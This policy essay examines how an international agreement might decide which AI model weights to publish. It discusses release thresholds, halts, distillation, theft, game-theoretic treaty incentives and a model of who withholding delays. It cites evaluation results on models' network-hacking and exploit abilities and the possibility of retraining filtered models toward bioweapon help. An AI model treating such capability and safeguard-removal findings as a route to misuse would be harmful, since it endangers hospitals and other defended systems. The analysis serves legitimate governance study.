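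For plutonium, later evidence weakened the case further. In 1962 the United States exploded a device that used reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the isotopes that bomb designers prefer to avoid, and got a yield of under 20 kilotons. The government kept the result secret until 1977, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* concludes that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, though some are less convenient. The case for diluting uranium has held up better, because a bomb-maker still has to enrich the diluted material.

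Like denatured nuclear fuel, a filtered AI model keeps most of its peaceful uses, and its safety depends on how long someone would need to undo the protection. The twelve scientists' warning about hidden plants also applies, because an estimate of that time is only as good as the estimator's knowledge of what an attacker already has, such as a separation plant or a private collection of virology data. In 1946, even eminent experts with access to all the secrets had to qualify their line between safe and dangerous a few weeks after drawing it.

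The nuclear precedent doesn't show that an AI agreement could enforce its limits as well as a nuclear one. The consultants believed that control was possible because uranium was indispensable to producing atomic energy. The State Department report said the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* likewise attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to the need for enriched uranium, and notes that the controls still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Model weights are much more like clay than uranium, since anyone can copy them.

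The case also does not show whether states would accept the division. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan, and the United Nations suspended the talks in 1949, so nobody ever ran a reactor under these rules.

### What a review can and can't change

The consultants expected to be wrong about details. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and they thought that an agency without the expertise to keep re-examining it would deserve no confidence. An AI agreement would also need the expertise to re-examine its threshold, and a schedule for doing so. At 14 points a year, the frontier would move almost as far between annual reviews as it did from GPT-5 to Astra.

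A review could move the threshold in either direction. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models might rise over time if the people who use them find threats and build protections together. That would help recipient states, because improvements in their own defences could move a capability from the withheld tier to the open one.

Tightening the threshold affects only future releases. If the council finds that last year's model can help build a weapon, it can refuse to approve the next one, but last year's stays on thousands of machines. The atomic authority, by contrast, could have stopped supplying fuel for a type of reactor that proved more dangerous than it had thought, and sent people to collect what was left. The council could ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which Tse and colleagues see as one of the main remaining points of control, to take the old model down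 or check who downloads it. That would make the model harder for new users to get, but nothing would change for those who already had it.

This makes it misleading to judge releases one at a time. Suppose developers publish one model a year, and each model adds a 1% chance per year, for as long as it circulates, that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Each release looks tolerable on its own, but by the tenth year ten models are in circulation, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade is 42%. The table shows what happens if a review stops new releases after five years, or if defences halve the risk from each model every year after its release. All the numbers are invented.

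| Chance of a catastrophe within ten years (illustrative) | Releases continue | Releases stop after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's risk stays at 1% a year | 42% | 33% |
| Defences halve each model's risk every year | 17% | 9% |

Stopping releases halfway helps less than one might expect, because the first five models stay in circulation. With these numbers, steady work on defence helps more. The calculation overstates the danger if attackers drop old models whenever they switch to the newest one, because the risks from each model then don't accumulate. It understates the danger if each new model is riskier than the last, as one would expect when the threshold keeps rising.

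The council also has to decide what happens when a review ends in deadlock, which is likely if both frontier states have to agree. Under a fixed threshold the stronger models would stay closed, but under an automatic twelve-month rule they would be released, so a state that wants the release would only have to block every change. A safer rule would let a model come up for testing after twelve months but require a passing result and a vote before anyone released the weights. Recipient states might reasonably complain that frontier states could then delay release forever by never voting.

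### Halting releases

The council might need to halt all new releases immediately in an emergency, for instance if it learned that a new training method makes any good programming model expert at hacking. A halt would keep stronger models from being added to those already in circulation while defenders caught up.

Barnett and Scher propose a much broader Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It would last until the field had good reason to think it could continue safely, which might take decades. They want governments to first build an Off Switch, the means to stop quickly if governments later decide to. One drawback they list is that the benefits of AI would arrive more slowly. If only releases were halted, this delay would mostly affect recipient states, because the frontier states could go on training and using their closed models.

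A halt on frontier training would interact badly with a release threshold that moves with time. If the parties stopped all frontier training in September 2026 but left the twelve-month rule in force, developers could publish models at Astra's level in September 2027. Nothing stronger would exist by then, so the rule would allow the release of even the most dangerous models. A treaty with both clauses would have to pause the twelve-month count whenever training stopped. A lag measured in points wouldn't cause this problem, since a model 14 points below the frontier would stay 14 points below it when the frontier stopped moving.

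The agreement also has to give someone the power to halt releases. If a halt required consensus, the state whose company was about to publish a model could block the halt. The agreement could instead let either frontier state, or perhaps ten of the recipient states, stop releases for ninety days, and require a wider vote to continue. Pausing should be easier than resuming, since the council can undo a pause but not a release. A frontier state might abuse this power to protect its own companies' sales, so the treaty could limit how often each state may call a halt.

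With all these clauses in place, a model at Astra's level would come up for testing in September 2027. Testers would first check whether specialists could retrain it to give serious help with a biological weapon. If they could, the model would go back to the developer for more filtering. Testers would then have it attack copies of hospital and utility networks. If the networks withstood the attacks and the council voted in favour, the developer would publish the weights. Otherwise, the ministry would have to wait, perhaps for several years, and make do with models that were worse at hacking and probably at writing software.

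## Models from outside the agreement, and when withholding still causes delay

The ministry wouldn't have to wait if a developer outside the agreement published an equally good model first. The council's rules bind only developers whose governments have signed, so outsiders' models limit a useful threshold in two ways. The lower limit is the best model already available to download, because an open tier that stops below it offers nothing new. The upper limit is the level that outsiders will reach within the time the parties hope to gain by withholding. The parties can gain a year, for example, only by withholding models that outsiders will need more than a year to match.

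### How much room there is

The strongest open-weight model of July 2026 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was Moonshot's Kimi K3, with a score of 157.3 (90% range 154.7 to 159.7). A closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had first passed that score on 5 March. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so open-weight models were then nearly five months behind the frontier. The 90% range for K3's score corresponds to a lag of between three and seven and a half months.

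In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 167, about 10 points more than K3. To know how long withholding Astra would work, the council needs to forecast how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier. Most published lags instead measure how long ago the frontier had the laggard's present ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, separates these two questions, which people often confuse.

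The same scores can be used to roughly forecast when an open-weight model will match Astra. The best open-weight model scored 144.8 in July 2025, so open models gained about 12.6 points in the following year. At that pace, one would match Astra in late April 2027, between seven and eight months after Astra's release. Under a twelve-month rule, the signatories couldn't publish a model at that level until September, so for the last four months they would be withholding a model when an equally strong one was already openly available. The forecast could easily be wrong by several months. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

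People who study K3 disagree about how much it changed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that it cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* finds less of a change, because K3's score fits the existing trend in Chinese models and its practical performance may be about what one would expect from a model of that size. Estimates of the lag also depend on which model is measured. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag than most, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't the best open model when it came out in April. Epoch AI's scores also put V4 Pro about eight months behind, but they put Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, only about five months behind.

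K3 is further behind the best American models in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The best models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. However, K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The ability to break into a small, badly defended network is therefore already below the lower limit, and withholding a model for that ability alone would achieve little.

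The room depends even more on who signs. If China stayed out, the closest competitor would be about 10 points behind Astra. If China signed, Moonshot would be inside the agreement. The best model from a company outside the United States and China then seems to be Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored 142.5, more than 24 points behind Astra, among the models Epoch AI lists up to early August. Outsiders could start from K3 instead, because its weights would still be in circulation and anyone could train them further. But the companies most likely to publish something much better would be inside the agreement.

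The lower limit also differs between users. K3 is far too large for a ministry with one or two chips, but it could run Google's Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model that scores 142.4. A model of the same size that scored 150 would be an improvement for that ministry, even though K3 is stronger and free. The signatories could therefore offer something new by publishing models that are unusually good for their size, without releasing any near the frontier.

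### Export controls on computers in the 1990s

American officials had faced a similar pair of limits when they controlled exports of high-performance computers, which can help engineers design nuclear weapons. The rules rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1995, *Building on the Basics*, a report by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, argued that the threshold had to be above the level of computers that had become impossible to control, but low enough to cover the machines that important military work required. Computers were hard to control when they were small and cheap, when manufacturers had sold many of them, and when buyers could expand them without the manufacturer's help.

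They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American military applications ran on computers of around 7,000 MTOPS or of 10,000 and above, so export controls could still restrict some of the computers these applications needed. From 1996 the government let civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. It then announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002, which raised the threshold to 190,000, about 27 times the 1996 figure.

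GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised the study in 1998 for offering little evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and for not examining what countries of concern could do with them. The threshold increases followed what manufacturers could sell. The military uses of a 7,000-MTOPS computer were still harmful in 2002, but the government had stopped trying to prevent them. GAO's criticism is relevant to an AI agreement because anyone who wants a higher threshold can claim that outsiders will soon have the technology anyway.

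Exporters still had one advantage over a developer that publishes weights, because each computer was a separate sale that the government could refuse even after approving a thousand others.

### Distillation, theft and cheaper training

A rival's open release is the most visible way to get a substitute, and it can come with little warning. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for eleven days before publishing the weights. The British and American institutes released their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. A council outside China could not have stopped the release and would have had hardly any time to prepare for it.

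Outsiders can also learn from a model they can't download. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that in distillation, a developer can copy the skills it wants from another model by choosing what to ask it. Much of this is legitimate. OpenAI sells tools for it, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to build Olmo 3, an open model. American companies object to adversarial distillation, in which competitors collect answers in breach of the provider's terms. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't be unusual for a heavy user.

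Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to the Manhattan Institute, but how much this helped is uncertain. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* suggests that K3's relative weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. A model of K3's size takes a long time to train, so Fable could probably have contributed only to the last stages, though Moonshot might have used earlier Claude models before that.

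Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations of their own. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that it can help a lab catch up much faster in a particular skill, but calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described very mixed. So even if American companies stopped adversarial distillation completely, Chinese developers would probably keep improving, but more slowly.

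An agreement could limit distillation of the withheld models by letting only their developers use them, but then defenders couldn't use them. It couldn't limit distillation of the open models at all, and outsiders could also use the open models as the starting point for their own.

Theft would remove the lag, since a thief gets the model itself and not an imitation. The parties can make theft harder by guarding the weights, but they can do much less about the falling cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

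Recent models also suggest large savings in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 142.0. Three months later, DeepSeek released a version of R1 that scores 142.2 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth as much. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores within two points of GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. These comparisons probably exaggerate how fast methods are improving, because open models' scores on public tests tend to be inflated and the totals exclude the compute used to train any teacher model. But it makes little difference to an outsider whether the savings came from a better algorithm or from someone else's model.

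A company that withholds a model's weights can still help competitors by announcing that the model exists and what it can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough persuades others that the same result is possible and worth the effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information about it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other labs followed with their own.

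Chips are the main remaining constraint, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of them between October 2024 and May 2025.

The same essay argues that restrictions push users towards unmonitored providers unless those users have a supervised alternative. Its evidence includes a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey shows only that employees break such workplace bans. Still, the argument gives the signatories a reason to keep the open tier close to the best outside models, because if it falls far behind, people will use outside models that the council hasn't tested.

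### Which groups withholding delays

All of this shortens the delay that withholding causes, but not equally for everyone. A spy agency has ways to get a substitute that a hospital doesn't. Commey (2026) models this difference mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

A laboratory has already built an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and a planner chooses how to release it in the interest of society as a whole. Three groups matter:

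- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model.
- Opportunistic adversaries have few skills and little money. Their number grows when access becomes cheap and easy.
- Defenders are many separate organisations and software maintainers, each protecting different systems.

The planner has four options. It can allow only hosted or gated access. It can give selected defenders a copy first and publish the weights later. It can publish the weights immediately with default safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Or it can publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

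Commey assumes that while the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute, so their waiting times are exponentially distributed. His baseline rate for adversaries is 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. For defenders, the rate is 0.70 a year and the average wait is about 1.43 years. He chose these rates as illustrations and didn't estimate them from data.

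If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates for each route add up. Suppose adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.60 from rival releases, 0.25 from distillation and 0.10 from theft. If the laboratory made theft impossible, the total would fall to 0.85 and the average wait would grow by only about six weeks. Preventing theft would add much more delay if the other routes were slow.

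Commey then compares how much access each group gets over time, discounting later access at 35% a year. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ and the discount rate is r, withholding leaves it with λ/(λ + r) of the access it would have had under immediate release. That is 0.95/1.30, or 73%, for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70/1.05, or 67%, for defenders. The fraction rises with λ, so adversaries keep a larger fraction of their access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

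Open releases from outside the agreement reduce this imbalance. When Moonshot published K3, adversaries and defenders could download it on the same day. If such releases added 1.0 a year to both rates, adversaries would have 85% of full access and defenders 83%. Withholding would then affect the two groups more equally, but it would delay both much less.

The result concerns only access, and Commey doesn't present it as an argument for release. He also asks how much a release would add to what each group can do by a given date. At his baseline rates, 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year without a release. A release would therefore give access to the other 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders, which favours the defenders if both groups find the model equally useful. But most opportunistic adversaries would still have no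 substitute by then, so as a group they would gain almost everything the model can do.

Release can also help adversaries more than defenders if the model is more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. After a year, release has added 0.68 units of capability for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders. In another example, defenders find substitutes faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders.

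In a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, there can be a tipping point in how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Society does better to keep control of the AI model if they find substitutes more slowly than this, and to publish it if they find them faster. There is no tipping point if opportunistic misuse is severe enough that control is always better, or if the benefits of open access are large enough that publishing is always better.

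### A head start for defenders

Commey uses the term "defender-first window" for a period when selected defenders get early use of a withheld model. The window gives them a head start only if they finish deploying their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public.

Let m be the rate at which selected defenders deploy, s the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish first within the window is m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t)). The first factor is the chance that they would finish first given unlimited time, and the second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

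If m = 2, meaning deployment takes six months on average, and s = 0.95, defenders would win a race with no time limit with a probability of 2/2.95, or 68%. The chance that either side finishes within a one-year window is 95%, so the chance that defenders win within the year is the product, 64%. Commey's baseline assumes slightly faster deployment (m = 2.5), which raises this to 70%.

| Average time to deploy | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Six-month window | Twelve-month window | No time limit |
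|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (m = 2) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 6 months (m = 2) | 6 months (s = 2) | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 years (m = 0.5) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 years (m = 0.5) | 6 months (s = 2) | 14% | 18% | 20% |

If a hospital needs two years to replace old equipment, a longer window helps it only a little. Deploying fixes faster helps much more, so money for patching would probably help the hospital more than another six months of secrecy. The formula describes one typical deployment and doesn't account for fixes that don't work or selected defenders who leak the model.

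Assuming a constant chance means that adversaries could find a substitute on the first day. This is realistic for theft but much less so for a rival's release, because outsiders usually trail the frontier by at least a few months. If a substitute always arrived after exactly seven and a half months, defenders who deploy in six months on average would have a 71% chance of finishing first. If the wait for a substitute were instead exponentially distributed with the same average, their chance of finishing first within a year would be 54%. Commey acknowledges that other distributions might describe some routes better.

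An agreement would also have to decide who counts as a selected defender. In the baseline, giving selected defenders an early copy produces a bit less than half the defensive reach of an open release. A health ministry in a recipient state might well be left off the list. Its hospitals would not benefit from the window and would face stronger attackers as soon as the window closed.

### Comparing the four policies

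Commey compares all four options by their effect on social welfare. He assumes that harm grows more than proportionally as adversaries pull further ahead of defenders. He also includes the general benefits of access, the harm from opportunistic misuse, and a one-off penalty for releasing a model that can't be recalled. He first calculated welfare with his baseline numbers, then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations and counted how often each policy came out best. He repeated this count with narrower and wider input ranges.

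| Policy | Welfare with baseline numbers (higher is better) | How often it is best, main ranges | How often it is best, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Hosted or gated access only | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

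The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and aren't probabilities that a policy is right. For example, hosted access is best in 8% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. The best policy in the baseline has a window of 1.72 years, but Commey allowed a maximum of two, so he warns against reading that result as a recommendation.

The case for control is weaker when adversaries find substitutes faster. Hosted access is best in 25% of combinations when they are slowest and 13% when they are fastest. Other inputs matter at least as much. Hosted access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38% in the highest. It is best in 6.5% when the benefits of openness are largest and 31.5% when they are smallest. Commey assumed that open release always has greater benefits than hosted access, and he says this assumption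 affects the results most.

This is why the policies can't be ranked by delay alone. Even a council that knew exactly how long each group needs to find a substitute would have to weigh other things before deciding whether to publish, including how many new attackers a release would create, how much good the model would do, and how much harm publication would cause. People who agree about every delay can still disagree about how bad a rare catastrophe would be.

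Commey's model supports keeping safeguards on open AI models. It assumes that removable safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' use by 13%. With those numbers, publishing with safeguards is much better than publishing without them. The real figures could be quite different if copies without safeguards are easy to find.

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model. The published lags don't supply them, because a particular group can't necessarily use an open model as soon as it appears. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, which a state agency can get much more easily than a small hospital. Records of past head starts would help. For GLM-5.3, for instance, Z.ai could publish how long its vetted partners took to fix what they found, and how many systems the fixes reached.

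Commey recommends reviewing a release decision whenever new foreign weights appear or the cost of running models falls sharply. The council could write this into the agreement. If an outsider published a model with Astra's general score in April 2027, the council would immediately test it, particularly for hacking. If it matched Astra at hacking, continuing to withhold Astra-level models would delay hardly anyone except users who preferred to get them from a signatory. If it trailed its closed rivals at hacking as badly as K3 had, withholding would still cause delay.

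## Whether a benefit open to everyone can persuade a state to sign

Suppose the council's open models are better than any model an outsider has published. A signatory's health ministry can download the newest one on the day it comes out, and so can the health ministry of a neighbouring country that refused to sign. The neighbour gets the same weights, though its government hasn't admitted inspectors or declared its data centres.

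Economists call a benefit like this non-excludable because its provider can't give it to some people and deny it to others. A developer could forbid use in non-member states in the model's licence, and hosting sites could block downloads from those states, but anyone with a copy could pass it on.

### The signing calculation

A self-interested government should ask what would change if it signed. Let b be the value of the open tier to this state, c the cost of joining, s the value of anything that only members get, and p the chance that this state's signature decides whether the release happens. The state signs when

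p × b + s > c

The formula multiplies b, the value of the open models to the state, by p, the chance that its signature is decisive, because the state gets the models anyway whenever its signature makes no difference. Suppose b is 100, the state gives up 10 by signing (c), and members get nothing extra. If developers will publish the models regardless, p is zero, so the state would give up 10 and gain nothing. This would be true even if the models were worth ten times as much. With b at 100, the state signs only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its signature is decisive.

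If outsiders have already published models that are nearly as good, b might be only 8, and then the state wouldn't sign even if its signature were certain to be decisive.

Governments also sign treaties for other reasons, such as pressure from allies or a wish to look responsible. The term s could include these reasons, but they have nothing to do with open models.

### Starting only when enough states have joined

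The agreement could raise p by setting a quorum, so that developers publish nothing under the agreement until a set number of states have signed. Almost all international environmental treaties need a minimum number of ratifications to take effect, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which adds that little is known about how well the rule promotes cooperation.

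If all forty recipient states have to sign and thirty-nine already have, the last state's signature is decisive, so that state compares 100 with 10 and signs. But a government that decides earlier must guess what the others will do. The table assumes that each of the other thirty-nine signs independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each other state signs | p × b if 30 of 40 must sign | p × b if all 40 must sign |
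|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14 | almost 0 |
| 80% | 10 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 95% | almost 0 | 14 |
| 99% | almost 0 | 68 |

With a quorum of thirty, signing is worthwhile for a state when the number of signatories looks likely to be close to thirty. If the others seem likely to reach the quorum without it, the state does better to stay out. With a quorum of forty, signing is worthwhile only if the state is very confident that all the others will sign.

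In practice, states sign publicly and at different times. This helps if the quorum is all forty states, because later signatories can see that earlier ones have joined. But it also gives the last state a veto, which it could use to demand something extra. With a quorum of thirty, once twenty-nine have signed, each of the remaining eleven would prefer to be one of the ten that stay out. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, compares joining a treaty to a game of chicken, in which every country would rather let others join but will join if too few do.

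*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) shows in a model that a binding minimum number of parties can keep a treaty stable even if only some countries join. Barrett notes that most real treaties end up with more parties than their minimum requires. He suspects that minimum-participation clauses usually help countries coordinate and do less to stop free-riding.

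A quorum also works only if states believe that developers would not publish without it, and at present they have little reason to believe that. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export licences for some advanced AI technology, but it promised near-automatic approval for open-source releases and would exempt technology that is already public. A government that expects Moonshot to publish anyway will put p close to zero. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* describes the same weakness in promises of the form "we will do more if you do", which are "cheap talk" if countries can freely go back on them.

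### Stopping releases when a state breaks the rules

A quorum gives states a reason to join but no reason to keep complying once the models are released. The agreement could therefore make each new release depend on every member's compliance. If one state expelled inspectors, developers would cancel that year's release.

If a year's release is worth 100 to each state and a year's duties cost 10, the threat of cancelling the release is large enough to deter a breach. But the other thirty-nine states, which had done nothing wrong, would then lose 3,900 in total. They would press for the release to go ahead, and so would developers that wanted foreign users. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* notes the same problem with environmental agreements, where a coalition that cuts its efforts because one country has left also punishes itself.

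Barrett explains when such a threat is believable. He assumes that countries can renegotiate at any time, so they will drop any punishment they would all prefer not to carry out. One of his examples has five identical countries. Each one that cooperates gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself.

A country that cooperates alone loses 1. If two cooperate, they get 6 − 4 = 2 each, while the other three get 6 each without cooperating. A third that joined would get 9 − 4 = 5, which is less than the 6 it already has, so the treaty stops at two members. If all five cooperated, they would get 11 each, but that arrangement wouldn't last. If one left, the other four could still get 8 each by continuing, so they wouldn't want to punish the one that left by stopping.

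In another example, each of 150 countries gives up 149 to provide every country, including itself, with a benefit of 1. All 150 can cooperate, because if one left, the others would lose nothing by stopping. But each country gains only 1 from the treaty. Barrett concludes that very large groups can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. When cooperation is more valuable, the remaining members are less willing to abandon it over one defector.

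The countries he describes are identical and all supply the same good, whereas in an AI agreement two states would supply most of the models and forty would supply restraint. His numbers therefore don't apply to an AI agreement, but the threat has the same problem there. If the frontier states value inspections in thirty-nine countries, they are unlikely to risk losing them by carrying out the threat when the fortieth cheats.

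The threat doesn't have to be certain, though. With these numbers, a state would be deterred if it saw more than a 10% chance that its breach would stop the release. If competition from outside models reduced the release's value to 20, the state would have to see more than a 50% chance.

A smaller punishment would be easier to believe. Barrett considers a strategy called Getting-Even, in which the punishment lasts as long as the offence. If a state kept inspectors out for three months, developers would delay the next release by three months. Assuming the loss is proportional to the delay, the state would save 2.5 and lose 25. The other states would still lose 975 between them, a quarter of what they would lose if developers cancelled the whole year's release. Even this strategy fails in Barrett's model when there are too many countries.

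The council could also let releases continue as long as, say, thirty-six of the forty states passed inspection. Compliant states would then keep receiving models if one state cheated, but up to four states could cheat without stopping the releases. If all forty had to pass, a single hostile government could stop the releases for everyone by expelling the inspectors.

### Leverage after each release

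The frontier states also lose leverage with each release. Suppose the agreement promises five annual releases, each worth 20 to a recipient state, and the duties cost that state 2 a year. Before the first release, the frontier states can threaten to withhold models worth 100. That falls to 80 after the first release and 20 after the fourth. After the fifth, they have nothing left to withhold, and the recipient state can leave, keep all five models and save the 2 a year.

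Inspections should therefore come before each year's release, so that a state can't take the model and then refuse inspection. An agreement without an end date would also help, since there would always be another release to lose. If models keep improving quickly, the next one may be worth more than all the earlier ones combined, and leverage would fall more slowly than in this example.

Recipient states also take a risk. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could break its promise to share benefits, leaving countries that had planned around those benefits more dependent than before. With open weights, recipients would keep the models they already have. But they couldn't recover the years in which they held back their own AI development, so they too would want the exchange to proceed in small steps.

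### Benefits that only members get

If p is close to zero, the members-only benefits have to be worth more than the cost of joining. In the example, s must exceed 10.

Computing power is probably the best benefit to reserve for members, because it makes the open models more useful. Suppose the open tier is worth 100 to a ministry that can run the largest models, but only 40 to one that can run only small ones. Free computing for members would be worth 60 to the second ministry, and its government would sign regardless of what other states did. The frontier states could cut off a government that broke the rules without harming anyone else, so the threat to do so would be much easier to believe.

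The cost could be modest at first. At $3 per chip per hour, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost about $1.7 million a year, or $67 million for forty states. A national health service would need far more than one copy of the model. Still, $67 million a year is far more than the United States has recently spent on something similar. Dennis and colleagues report that its export bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy access to American AI.

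They suggest that cloud access may suit providers better than paying for chips, because a provider can scale it up or down and the recipient doesn't have to invest in hardware. They also warn that computing power is of little use without people who know how to use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already supports training through technical cooperation projects in its member states, and an AI agreement could do the same. But trained people may leave. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

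A vote on the release threshold is another benefit that non-members can't have. It would cost the frontier states little money, but one vote in forty-two would rarely change a result. A vote would be worth more, especially to governments with weak defences against hacking, if a small group of states could halt a release.

Environmental agreements have used trade in this way. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between parties and non-parties. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such deterrent against free-riding. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate agreement whose members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders couldn't get. Access to advanced chips could be that benefit in an AI agreement, as in Belfield's proposal.

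Everyone can download the open models, but China already plans an extra benefit for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. In a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), its commerce ministry promises to make technology exports between members easier when the exports are needed for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making.

According to research cited in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, a treaty must give countries a reason to join with serious commitments, a reason to stay in and a reason to comply. A quorum helps only with joining. Members-only computing can help with all three, provided it continues year after year and stops when a state breaks the rules. The open tier would still benefit every country, but it could only supplement the other benefits that recipient states get from the bargain.

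### What China would give up

The calculation is different for China because its signature is almost certain to decide whether there is an agreement worth having. Free-riding is therefore a smaller problem than what China would give up, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models and would have to stop.

According to Cheung and Wang, China has three main interests in publishing models. One is to ease its shortage of computing power. When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers elsewhere improve it with their own time and chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

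Cheung and Wang don't measure how much this helps. People have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, but many are probably small adaptations that don't help Alibaba build its next model. Delaying publication would reduce this help but not end it, since people could still work on models in the open tier.

China also has an interest in supporting its own chips. Liang says that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Nvidia's CUDA software has long kept developers on its hardware. Chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights are public, which helps them build an alternative. Withholding the weights would probably hurt this interest less than it seems, because a developer could give them to Huawei privately.

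The loss of standing abroad would be harder to replace. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt open Chinese models will come to accept the technical standards and rules that go with them. The companies benefit too. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said in 2025 that publishing models had made the company known and brought in paying customers, and that Americans wouldn't trust a Chinese company's API if its models were closed.

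Some Chinese companies have already decided that openness isn't always worth it. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' hacking abilities before release.

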